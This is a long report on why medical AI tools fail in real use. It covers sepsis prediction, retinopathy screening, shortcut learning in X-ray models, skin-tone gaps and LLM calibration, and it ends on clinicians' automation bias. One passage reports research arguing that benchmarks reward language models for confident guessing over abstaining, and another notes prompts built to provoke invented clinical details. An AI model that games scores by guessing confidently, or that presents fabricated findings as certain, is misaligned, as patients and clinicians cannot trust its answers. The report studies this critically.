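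*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. It also no longer depended much on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis).

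Even so, the four systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of them | AUC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
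| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

With these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Georgia or Ohio. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking it could miss many of the cases it expected to catch. MetroHealth has the highest AUC of the four, but sepsis is much rarer there than in Oregon, so a smaller share of its flagged patients have it.

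The figures leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The definition of sepsis still depends on doctors' actions, since an infection counts as "suspected" only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. So a patient whose sepsis went untreated throughout the stay counts as not having it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

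Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show that the model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. They ran the locally trained model at the Mass General Brigham hospitals while hiding its output from clinicians, and scored the same predictions against three official definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition the CDC uses for surveillance. Sepsis was more than twice as common under Sepsis-3 (2.9% of encounters) as under the Medicare definition (1.2%). The model's scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even among patients with the highest scores, fewer than half had sepsis.

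A hospital's alert settings can also change the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. With the common method, which uses each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86. They then checked each stay hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a given score. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. When they also muted repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often had early false alerts, and the muting that followed silenced alerts closer to the onset.

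The study by Tuttle and colleagues is a preprint from one hospital group, and its hourly result probably underestimates how well locally trained versions perform. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 when they judged individual scores over the same eight hours. Some of the difference also comes from the method. Tuttle and colleagues compared only patients at the same hour of their stay, so ranking new arrivals above patients who had been stable for days did not improve the model's result. But a nurse on the ward receives alerts one at a time, and the hourly figure is closer to that experience than a figure based on the highest score of a completed stay.

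Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and 95 had the new one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the newer version, but the results still matter for hospitals that have not switched.

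Even imperfect alerts may help. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. They consider the study prone to bias, because it compared two periods and identified patients from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis also diagnose milder cases.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it in time. When Google tested a screening system for it in Thailand, the country had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's software had shown more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests and could in principle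 give a result within ten minutes.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's AI system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. Google had trained the system on high-quality photographs and set it to reject pictures below a certain standard, but the nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%.

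Under the study rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed healthy eyes, and they lost time retaking or editing them. The software also ran on remote servers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said her patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

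Rejecting a blurred picture is sensible, since a guess could miss disease. But a rejection could also lead to an unnecessary journey for the patient, a problem that a test on sharp images could not have revealed. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This saved patients unnecessary journeys without requiring more accurate software.

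The programme's accuracy results were good, although news reports treated the trial as a failure. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening retinopathy, while regional retina specialists reading the same images caught 84.8%. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. A ministry planning a national programme would need the referral rate as well as the accuracy results, because the number of referrals determines how many specialists it must have.

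Google has since licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India (Hagen, *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*). *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked the system's results for a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients it had screened in India. Its sensitivity for severe or worse disease was 97.0%, and its specificity was 96.4%. It rated the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none passed as healthy. Several of the researchers work for Google, but samples this large from routine use are unusual. The result suggests that a tool can do well in the field once its makers understand the conditions there.

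The result does not apply to other eye-screening software. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared several algorithms for use in Indian public clinics and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. An algorithm with a specificity of 14% would refer 86 of every 100 people who don't have the disease.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

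Some tools fail in a new place because of shortcut learning, which means they rely on a feature that often appears with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Training adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The network can use any pattern that improves the match, whether that is a shadow on the lung or text in the corner of the image.

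Zech, Badgeley and colleagues showed this for pneumonia in their 2018 paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about a third showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about one in a hundred did. Because of this difference, a program that based its predictions only on which hospital an image came from would reach an AUC of 0.86 on the pooled images. Neural networks can easily identify the hospital, because scanners process images differently and the metal markers that technicians use to show left and right vary in style and position. A network they trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time.

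Their pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.82 on images from a third source in Indiana. So it had learned something about pneumonia, but less than the first figure implied. Testing on held-back images from the original hospitals could not reveal the problem because the shortcut worked equally well on those images.

Researchers repeated this error on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, many teams collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from new public databases and took their comparison images from older collections. A model could then treat nearly any difference between the collections, such as the lettering, the cropping or the way patients held their shoulders, as a sign of COVID-19. One popular comparison set consisted of children between one and five years old, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, so a model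 could do well by telling children from adults. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) worked out what such models relied on. They trained networks in the usual way and got near-perfect results on images from the same sources as the training data, but performance fell steeply on images from other hospitals. They then mapped the pixels that most influenced each answer, and many lay outside the lungs, on text markers and at the edges of the image. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive. It altered the lungs, as it should, but also the markers and borders.

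These models date from the first years of the pandemic, and developers now know to be wary of comparison images from a separate source, but the underlying problem remains. The LLMs that Gu and colleagues tested in 2025 beat chance on image questions with the image removed, so they must have used clues other than the scan. An antibiotic order helped the first Epic model's score in much the same way as the metal marker helped the pneumonia model.

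### Patients unlike those in the training data

Skin-lesion software learns from photographs, and for years most of the available photographs showed light skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 images with a range of skin tones and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, then tested how well three existing algorithms separated malignant lesions from benign ones. The AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and between 0.50 and 0.57 on the darkest, which is close to guessing.

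All three algorithms had done much better in their original tests, so the new images were also harder overall. But difficulty alone cannot explain the gap between skin tones, because the gap closed when the researchers trained the algorithms further on the diverse images. They also found that dermatologists who labelled photographs by eye were less accurate on dark skin, so a model trained on such labels would copy their mistakes. The algorithms are several years old, and the figures may not apply to current products. They do show that overall accuracy measured mostly on light-skinned patients is no evidence of accuracy on dark-skinned ones.

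Age can make as much difference. Tuttle and colleagues applied an alert threshold of 25 to all adults and found that the sepsis model failed in opposite ways in younger and older patients.

| Per 1,000 hospitalisations | Under 34 | Over 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 7 | 70 |
| Caught | 2 to 3 | 47 |
| Missed | 4 to 5 | 23 |
| False alarms | 8 | 299 |

Older patients often have abnormal pulses and laboratory results for reasons other than sepsis, which probably explains why nearly a third of those without sepsis set off an alert. Alerts were rare in younger patients, and the model missed about two thirds of their sepsis cases, though that share is uncertain because only 54 younger patients had sepsis. No single alert threshold suits both groups, and the model would perform very differently on a ward for the elderly than it does on average across the hospital. The model covers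 only adults, and these results don't show how well it would work for children, whose normal pulse and breathing rate differ from adults' and change as they grow.

A sepsis model's AUC also depends on how ill the patients without sepsis are. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 over all encounters, but 68% of those were patients sent home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and most were easy to rank below a septic patient. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. Adding many fairly healthy people to a test raises the AUC even if the model gets no better at the difficult decisions. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the same pattern between hospitals for the first version, which did worse in the centres that most need help with sepsis, those with more sepsis, more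 cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once.

A performance gap between patient groups is not inevitable, but only measurement can show whether there is one. All three 2026 studies of the revised model looked at race and sex. Wong and colleagues found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the AUC was 0.84 for white patients and 0.89 for Black patients, and the same for men and women.

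### General LLMs as readers of scans

A fracture detector is outside its tested range when someone uses it on patients unlike those it was tested on. A general LLM that accepts images has no tested range for reading scans unless someone has tested it on that task. Doctors and patients now upload scans to such models anyway.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compares five AI models with radiologists on 50 difficult cases that an expert can diagnose on sight. The researchers tested GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 through the models' public websites. Fully qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and trainees 45%. GPT-5 did best of the models, with 30%.

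The researchers say they deliberately biased the set towards complex cases because public test sets contain mostly common conditions, which makes models look better than they would on subtle findings. GPT-5's 30% accuracy on the set is therefore not a measure of how often it would be right about an ordinary chest X-ray. The set also cannot be used to measure how often a model would report disease in a normal scan, which matters because someone who uploads an image out of worry will often have a normal one.

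The models are also more than a year old. The same group later reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, got about half of the cases right, more than the trainees but still far fewer than the radiologists. Later models may be better still. A more lasting difference is that a radiologist reading a CT scan may have to search hundreds of images for something that may be visible in only a few, while a patient who uploads one picture has already decided where the model should look.

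### Why the tool gives no warning

Of the systems in these examples, only the eye-screening software, which rejected blurred photographs, produced an error message when conditions changed. The others gave no warning because of how they calculate scores. Logistic regression will calculate a probability for any patient whose record has the right fields, including one unlike anybody in the training data. A network that sorts X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" divides its confidence between those two answers, even if the image shows a knee. Neither calculation measures how familiar the case is, and the network can even become more confident as images become less like those it was trained on.

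Developers can add a separate check that screens the inputs first, but someone then has to decide what happens to the patients whose inputs fail it. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compares two eye-screening products on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR gave no result for 438 patients (25.5%) because it could not analyse their images, so a clinic using it would have to examine many people in some other way. RetCAD recommended excluding images from 120 patients because of their quality but still produced a score for them, which a busy user may treat like any other score.

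Checks of this sort catch blurred images and missing values. They are much less likely to catch a sharp photograph of a skin tone that was rare in the training data. They can't catch a change in definition or local practice, because it leaves no trace in the individual patient's data. A pulse of 110 and a raised white cell count look the same whether a hospital identifies sepsis from billing codes or from organ damage. Detecting the change requires comparing the scores with what later happened to that hospital's patients.

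## Why a system can be wrong and sound certain

A hospital can check a tool's past scores against what later happened to its patients. Someone looking at a single result has only the confidence expressed with it, which may be a probability beside a suspected fracture, a percentage in a chatbot's reply, or the reply's assured tone. Each of these looks like the chance that the answer is right, but they come from different processes, and none necessarily matches that chance.

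### Output probabilities, token probabilities and stated confidence

An image detector calculates a score for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. Scores of 2 for "fracture" and 0 for "no fracture" give an 88% probability of a fracture. Scores of 4 and 0 give 98%, although the answer is the same. Training tends to inflate the scores because it favours settings that put more probability on the correct label, and larger scores keep doing this even after the detector classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The detector makes more mistakes on new images, but its scores stay just as large.

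An LLM applies the softmax to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probability of the letter "B" and treat it as the model's confidence in that option. In free text, token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. A model might split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so each looks doubtful even though both name the same diagnosis. Once a reply has reached "myocardial", the word "infarction" is almost certain to follow, even if the patient has a different condition.

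A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the figure to agree with its token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for four LLMs on medical exam questions in which "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" replaced the correct option. The small model Llama 3 8B stated an average confidence of 97%, but its token probabilities gave the chosen options an average of 28%, close to the 25% of an even split between four options. GPT-4o's averages nearly matched, at 86% stated and 88% from its token probabilities, but it picked the option that the researchers counted as correct only 38% of the time. Agreement between the two kinds of confidence is therefore no evidence that either is right.

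Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so they have to judge it from the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 142 factual questions and found no hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 75.3% of the wrong answers. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Based on the study's figures, withholding every hedged answer would have removed about one answer in six and lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%. Only 28 of the questions tested clinical knowledge, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

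### Expected calibration error

To measure how far confidence departs from accuracy, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, for example 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. They compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

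Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

The vertical bars in the formula stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. If 90 of the answers at 60% confidence had been right, the model's average confidence and its overall accuracy would both be 75%, so it would look perfectly calibrated even though its ECE would be 0.30.

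Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also becomes less reliable when nearly all the answers fall into one or two confidence bins, as happens with very overconfident models, so some researchers also use bins that each hold the same number of answers. A model with a low ECE may still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which matters for several of the remedies below.

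### Training that rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why LLMs make up plausible falsehoods. The explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper proves that this produces errors even if every sentence in the collection is true. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links people to their birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

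The same reasoning should apply to medicine. The symptoms of pneumonia appear in many texts, while the dose of a rarely used drug or the title of an obscure trial may appear in only one. A made-up dose reads as fluently as a correct description of pneumonia because the model generates both in the same way.

Developers then train the model further to give useful answers, and they could use this stage to teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A medical exam without penalties for wrong answers creates the same incentive to guess.

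Human raters can add to the problem. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. OpenAI's 2023 figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, were an early sign that later training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

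OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that confident errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Its proof about pretraining is solid within its assumptions. Its argument about tests explains why a developer who wants a high score would train a model to guess, but not how much of today's overconfidence comes from tests rather than from developers' other choices. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which can reward abstention in its own training regardless of how public benchmarks score it.

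### Missing facts and false details

Some confident errors come from the input. Dataset shift can make a previously well-calibrated score overconfident, and Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data among the causes of LLM errors. An ordinary-looking prompt can also leave out a fact the answer depends on.

Sadi and colleagues tested this by asking each question twice, once in full and once without its subject. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, in only 33.7% of cases. When they answered, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often than they had with the complete questions, and only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption about it. A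 patient who writes "I took two of the tablets, is that too many?" without naming the drug might get an equally confident reply based on the model's guess about which drug it was.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used GPT-4.1-mini to delete the most informative clinical clue from each of about 2,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam and the AMBOSS question bank. They also created versions with an option to abstain. Reviewers checked 49 of the shortened questions and judged that a clinician should abstain, or ask for more information, in 38. The Qwen models whose answers they reviewed abstained in 5 of those 38 cases, and in 2 of the 11 where abstention was unnecessary.

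The full experiment covered open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and four OpenAI models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1. Deleting the clue raised abstention only slightly in many of the open-weight models. On AMBOSS questions, for example, abstention rose from 15% to 21% in Qwen2.5 14B and from 1% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the published AMBOSS results, all four OpenAI models had an abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition. That looks like an artefact of the method, because GPT-4o chose a similar option 38% of the time in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues. The instruction to make a "best effort" to select the correct answer may also have lowered abstention in every model.

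Even without the clue, GPT-4.1 answered 60% of the AMBOSS questions correctly, down from 76%. Many of the shortened questions still contained enough information for a good guess, so a model that abstained on all of them would have missed many correct answers. A guess that is right 60% of the time may help a doctor drawing up a differential diagnosis, but it is dangerous if presented as settled. Rao and colleagues likewise found the models weakest on the differential diagnosis, which doctors draw up while facts are still missing.

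False details in a prompt can also lead to confident errors. Suppose a patient's message mentions an abnormal result from a blood test that does not exist. An LLM generates a likely continuation of its prompt, and medical texts that report a test result rarely discuss whether the test exists. The model may therefore explain what the result means and base a diagnosis on it. Machcha and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Omar and colleagues that found LLMs highly vulnerable to prompts designed to trigger invented clinical content. False details can also enter a prompt by accident, since patients misremember test names and doctors copy old mistakes from one note to the next. The resulting error is hard to spot because the reply is consistent with everything the user wrote.

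### Do larger or newer models do better?

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They first asked the questions normally, then added warnings that the information might be incomplete, and finally removed the correct option. The last two columns of the table give the results after the correct option was removed.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
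|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 0.04 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 0.12 | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 0.19 | 37% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 0.17 | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 0.49 | 24% | 76% |

On normal questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, and only 3.4% of its answers were both wrong and highly confident, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o. When the correct option was removed, GPT-5 picked one of the remaining wrong options about four times in five, more often than GPT-4o. But its stated confidence was above 80% in less than a quarter of those errors, compared with more than two thirds for GPT-4o. GPT-5 therefore did worse on these questions if judged by its answers alone, but a user who discarded answers with low stated confidence would have found it much safer.

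The study's title refers to missing clinical information, but the researchers never removed any. The warnings told models that facts might be missing from questions that were unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence. "Insufficient information" is also an awkward label for a question that contains all the facts but lacks the right option. A doctor might know the answer, see that it isn't listed and hesitate over what to choose. When Bedi and colleagues used the clearer option "None of the other answers", DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by only about 9 percentage points. The low abstention rates therefore show that these models often choose a wrong answer when no right one is available, but they don't measure how the models respond to an incomplete patient history.

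In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) examined whether size or prompting helps when a model answers questions about medical images. They tested eight open-weight models from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They asked each question 20 times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed.

All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were often more accurate, but they also tended to be more confident. The version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters had 56% accuracy and 86% confidence, while the version with 32 billion had 65% accuracy and 95% confidence. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse calibrated in seven.

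Prompting didn't reliably help either. Byun and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, warned them of a penalty for wrong answers, and asked for confidence figures in several ways. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each worked best, but on open-ended questions it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence only from 0.42 to 0.36. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) also studies stated confidence on medical images, using models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. It concludes that on questions requiring several steps of clinical reasoning, stated confidence still can't meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones.

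GPT-5 is the newest proprietary model in any of these studies, and its developer and others have since released stronger ones. Results for small open-weight models are weak evidence about those newer systems. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that stated confidence can become much better calibrated between generations, and open-weight models show similar signs of improvement. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 81% of the wrong answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B contained no hedge, compared with 61% for its successor, Gemma 4 31B. But the successor did not ask for missing information any more often. These studies therefore don't establish that current frontier models are as overconfident as Mistral 7B, or that better calibration on complete exam questions carries over to incomplete histories.

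### Rescaling the probabilities

If a model's answers at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, the simplest fix is to display 60%. Platt scaling makes this correction using logistic regression. Developers collect cases with known answers, record the model's confidence and whether it was right for each case, and fit a regression that converts the original confidence into a corrected one.

Byun and colleagues found that Platt scaling worked better than any prompt. For the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open-ended ones. The remaining error was about 0.10 when measured with bins of equal size, so the improvement was smaller than the ECE suggests, but still large.

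Rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence. In the worked example above, it would lower the confidence scores from 90% to 60% and from 60% to 55%, and the ECE would fall from 0.175 to zero. The model would still give the same 85 wrong answers, and the two groups would still be almost equally unreliable. Platt scaling also keeps the order of the answers, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one stays above it. The correction depends on the cases used to fit it, so developers who fit the curve in a specialist clinic would have to check it again before using it in a screening programme.

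### Agreement across repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single reply does not show. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. If 12 of 20 replies name pneumonia, the confidence in pneumonia is 60%. For open-ended questions, software first groups replies that mean the same thing, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as agreement. The method works without token probabilities, which some providers do not supply.

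Measuring agreement between repeated replies to the same question works best for detecting fabricated facts that vary from one reply to the next, such as invented dissertation titles. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. In the study by Byun and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had an average agreement of 94% but an accuracy of 61%. A misleading feature of an image, or a false detail in the prompt, can push all 20 replies towards the same wrong answer. Agreement was still generally better calibrated than stated confidence. Generating 20 short answers takes little computation, but step-by-step reasoning increases the computation for each one by a factor of 20 to 50.

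### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list that has a known chance of containing the right one. A hospital might want lists that include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. It takes past diagnosed cases that the model was not trained on and records the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis in each. Suppose that probability was at least 8% in 90% of these cases. For each new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 8%. When the model's probability is spread across several diagnoses, more of them reach 8% and the list gets longer.

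The formal guarantee is

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where x is the patient's data, y the correct diagnosis, C(x) the list and α the error rate that the hospital accepts, here 10%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the threshold comes from how the model actually performed on the past cases. With a poor model, the lists just get longer.

The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new patient might just as well have been one of the past cases. Dataset shift violates this assumption. If the hospital set its threshold on complete records and then used the software on patients whose histories were still incomplete, the lists might contain the right diagnosis far less than 90% of the time, and nothing on the screen would show it.

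The 90% is also an average. Among 1,000 patients, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the 800 with common conditions and only 70% of the 200 with rare ones, and still reach 90% overall. A doctor seeing a patient with a rare condition would be wrong to expect 90%. Developers can set separate thresholds for groups they can identify in advance, but each group needs enough past cases of its own, and nobody knows before diagnosis which patients have a rare disease.

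In the study by Machcha and colleagues, conformal prediction detected uncertainty that the models' choices did not show. When they deleted the key clue from AMBOSS questions, GPT-4.1's average list of possible answers grew from 2.4 options to 3.3, although the model never chose to abstain. But the lists can also be too long to help. In one setting, GPT-4o mini's average list had 5.71 options without an abstention option and 6.71 with it, an increase of exactly one, which suggests that the lists included every option. Such a list meets the 90% target without ruling anything out. The increase also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that offering an abstention option makes models more uncertain, since part of the growth may just reflect the extra option.

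### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether a case resembles the training data before trusting the system's answer. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that summarize its features. Software can compare a new image's numbers with those of the training images and flag the new image if it differs from them more than almost all of them differ from each other. A chest X-ray tool should then flag a photograph of a knee.

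A check for unfamiliar images can reject some that the tool would read correctly and pass others that it would misread. A new scanner may change every image slightly without hiding the disease, and a strict check would then reject images that the tool can read. An early tumour that looks like the healthy tissue in thousands of training images would pass. The check is even harder for a general LLM, because its training text covers so much, and developers disclose so little about it, that nobody outside the company can say which patients are unfamiliar.

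For models that accept images, researchers can instead test whether the answer depends on the image. Byun and colleagues collected ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, then used the variation in the answers to estimate the risk that the model was relying on language habits instead of the image. Combining this estimate with the model's confidence can change how answers rank by confidence, which Platt scaling can't do, and it raised the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by an average of 5.3 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL 8B on open-ended questions, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.75. The gains were inconsistent on closed questions, where a different signal based on token probabilities worked better.

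### Abstention, coverage and error

A system abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system can usually reduce its selective risk by answering fewer cases, but the size of the reduction depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

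In the worked example, the system makes 85 errors when it answers all 200 cases, an error rate of 42.5%. If it answers only when its confidence is 90%, coverage falls to 50%, so half the patients get no answer, but the error rate falls only to 40%. If only 5 of the 85 errors had been among the answers at 90% confidence, the same rule would have reduced the error rate to 5%.

Someone also has to choose how confident a model must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in the test and scoring answers to match. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer gains one point and "I don't know" scores zero. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so abstaining is better. The rule fails if the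 model's confidence is wrong. A model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time would still answer, and would lose 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 = 3 points on average.

For a diagnostic tool, the threshold should reflect the harm a wrong answer can do and how quickly a person can take over. A hospital with a specialist on call can use a high threshold, but a rural clinic whose patients would wait weeks to see a specialist may prefer a less certain answer. Overall coverage also does not show which patients get no answer. A system that abstains mainly on patients who were rare in its training data may have the same error rate for every group when it does answer, yet leave most people in some groups without an answer.

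## How clinicians respond to wrong advice from AI

When a system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, the harm depends partly on how the clinician responds. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows bad advice, for example by treating a bleed that the software wrongly reported. In an error of omission, a clinician misses something because the software did not flag it. Clinicians also reject correct advice, so telling them to trust software less would solve only part of the problem.

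### Why clinicians defer to software

Anchoring is the tendency for a first answer to influence later judgement. A doctor who sees "pneumonia" on the screen before examining the patient will tend to look for signs of pneumonia, and may explain away a finding that doesn't fit. Doctors also anchor on their own first ideas, but software can give them a first answer for every patient.

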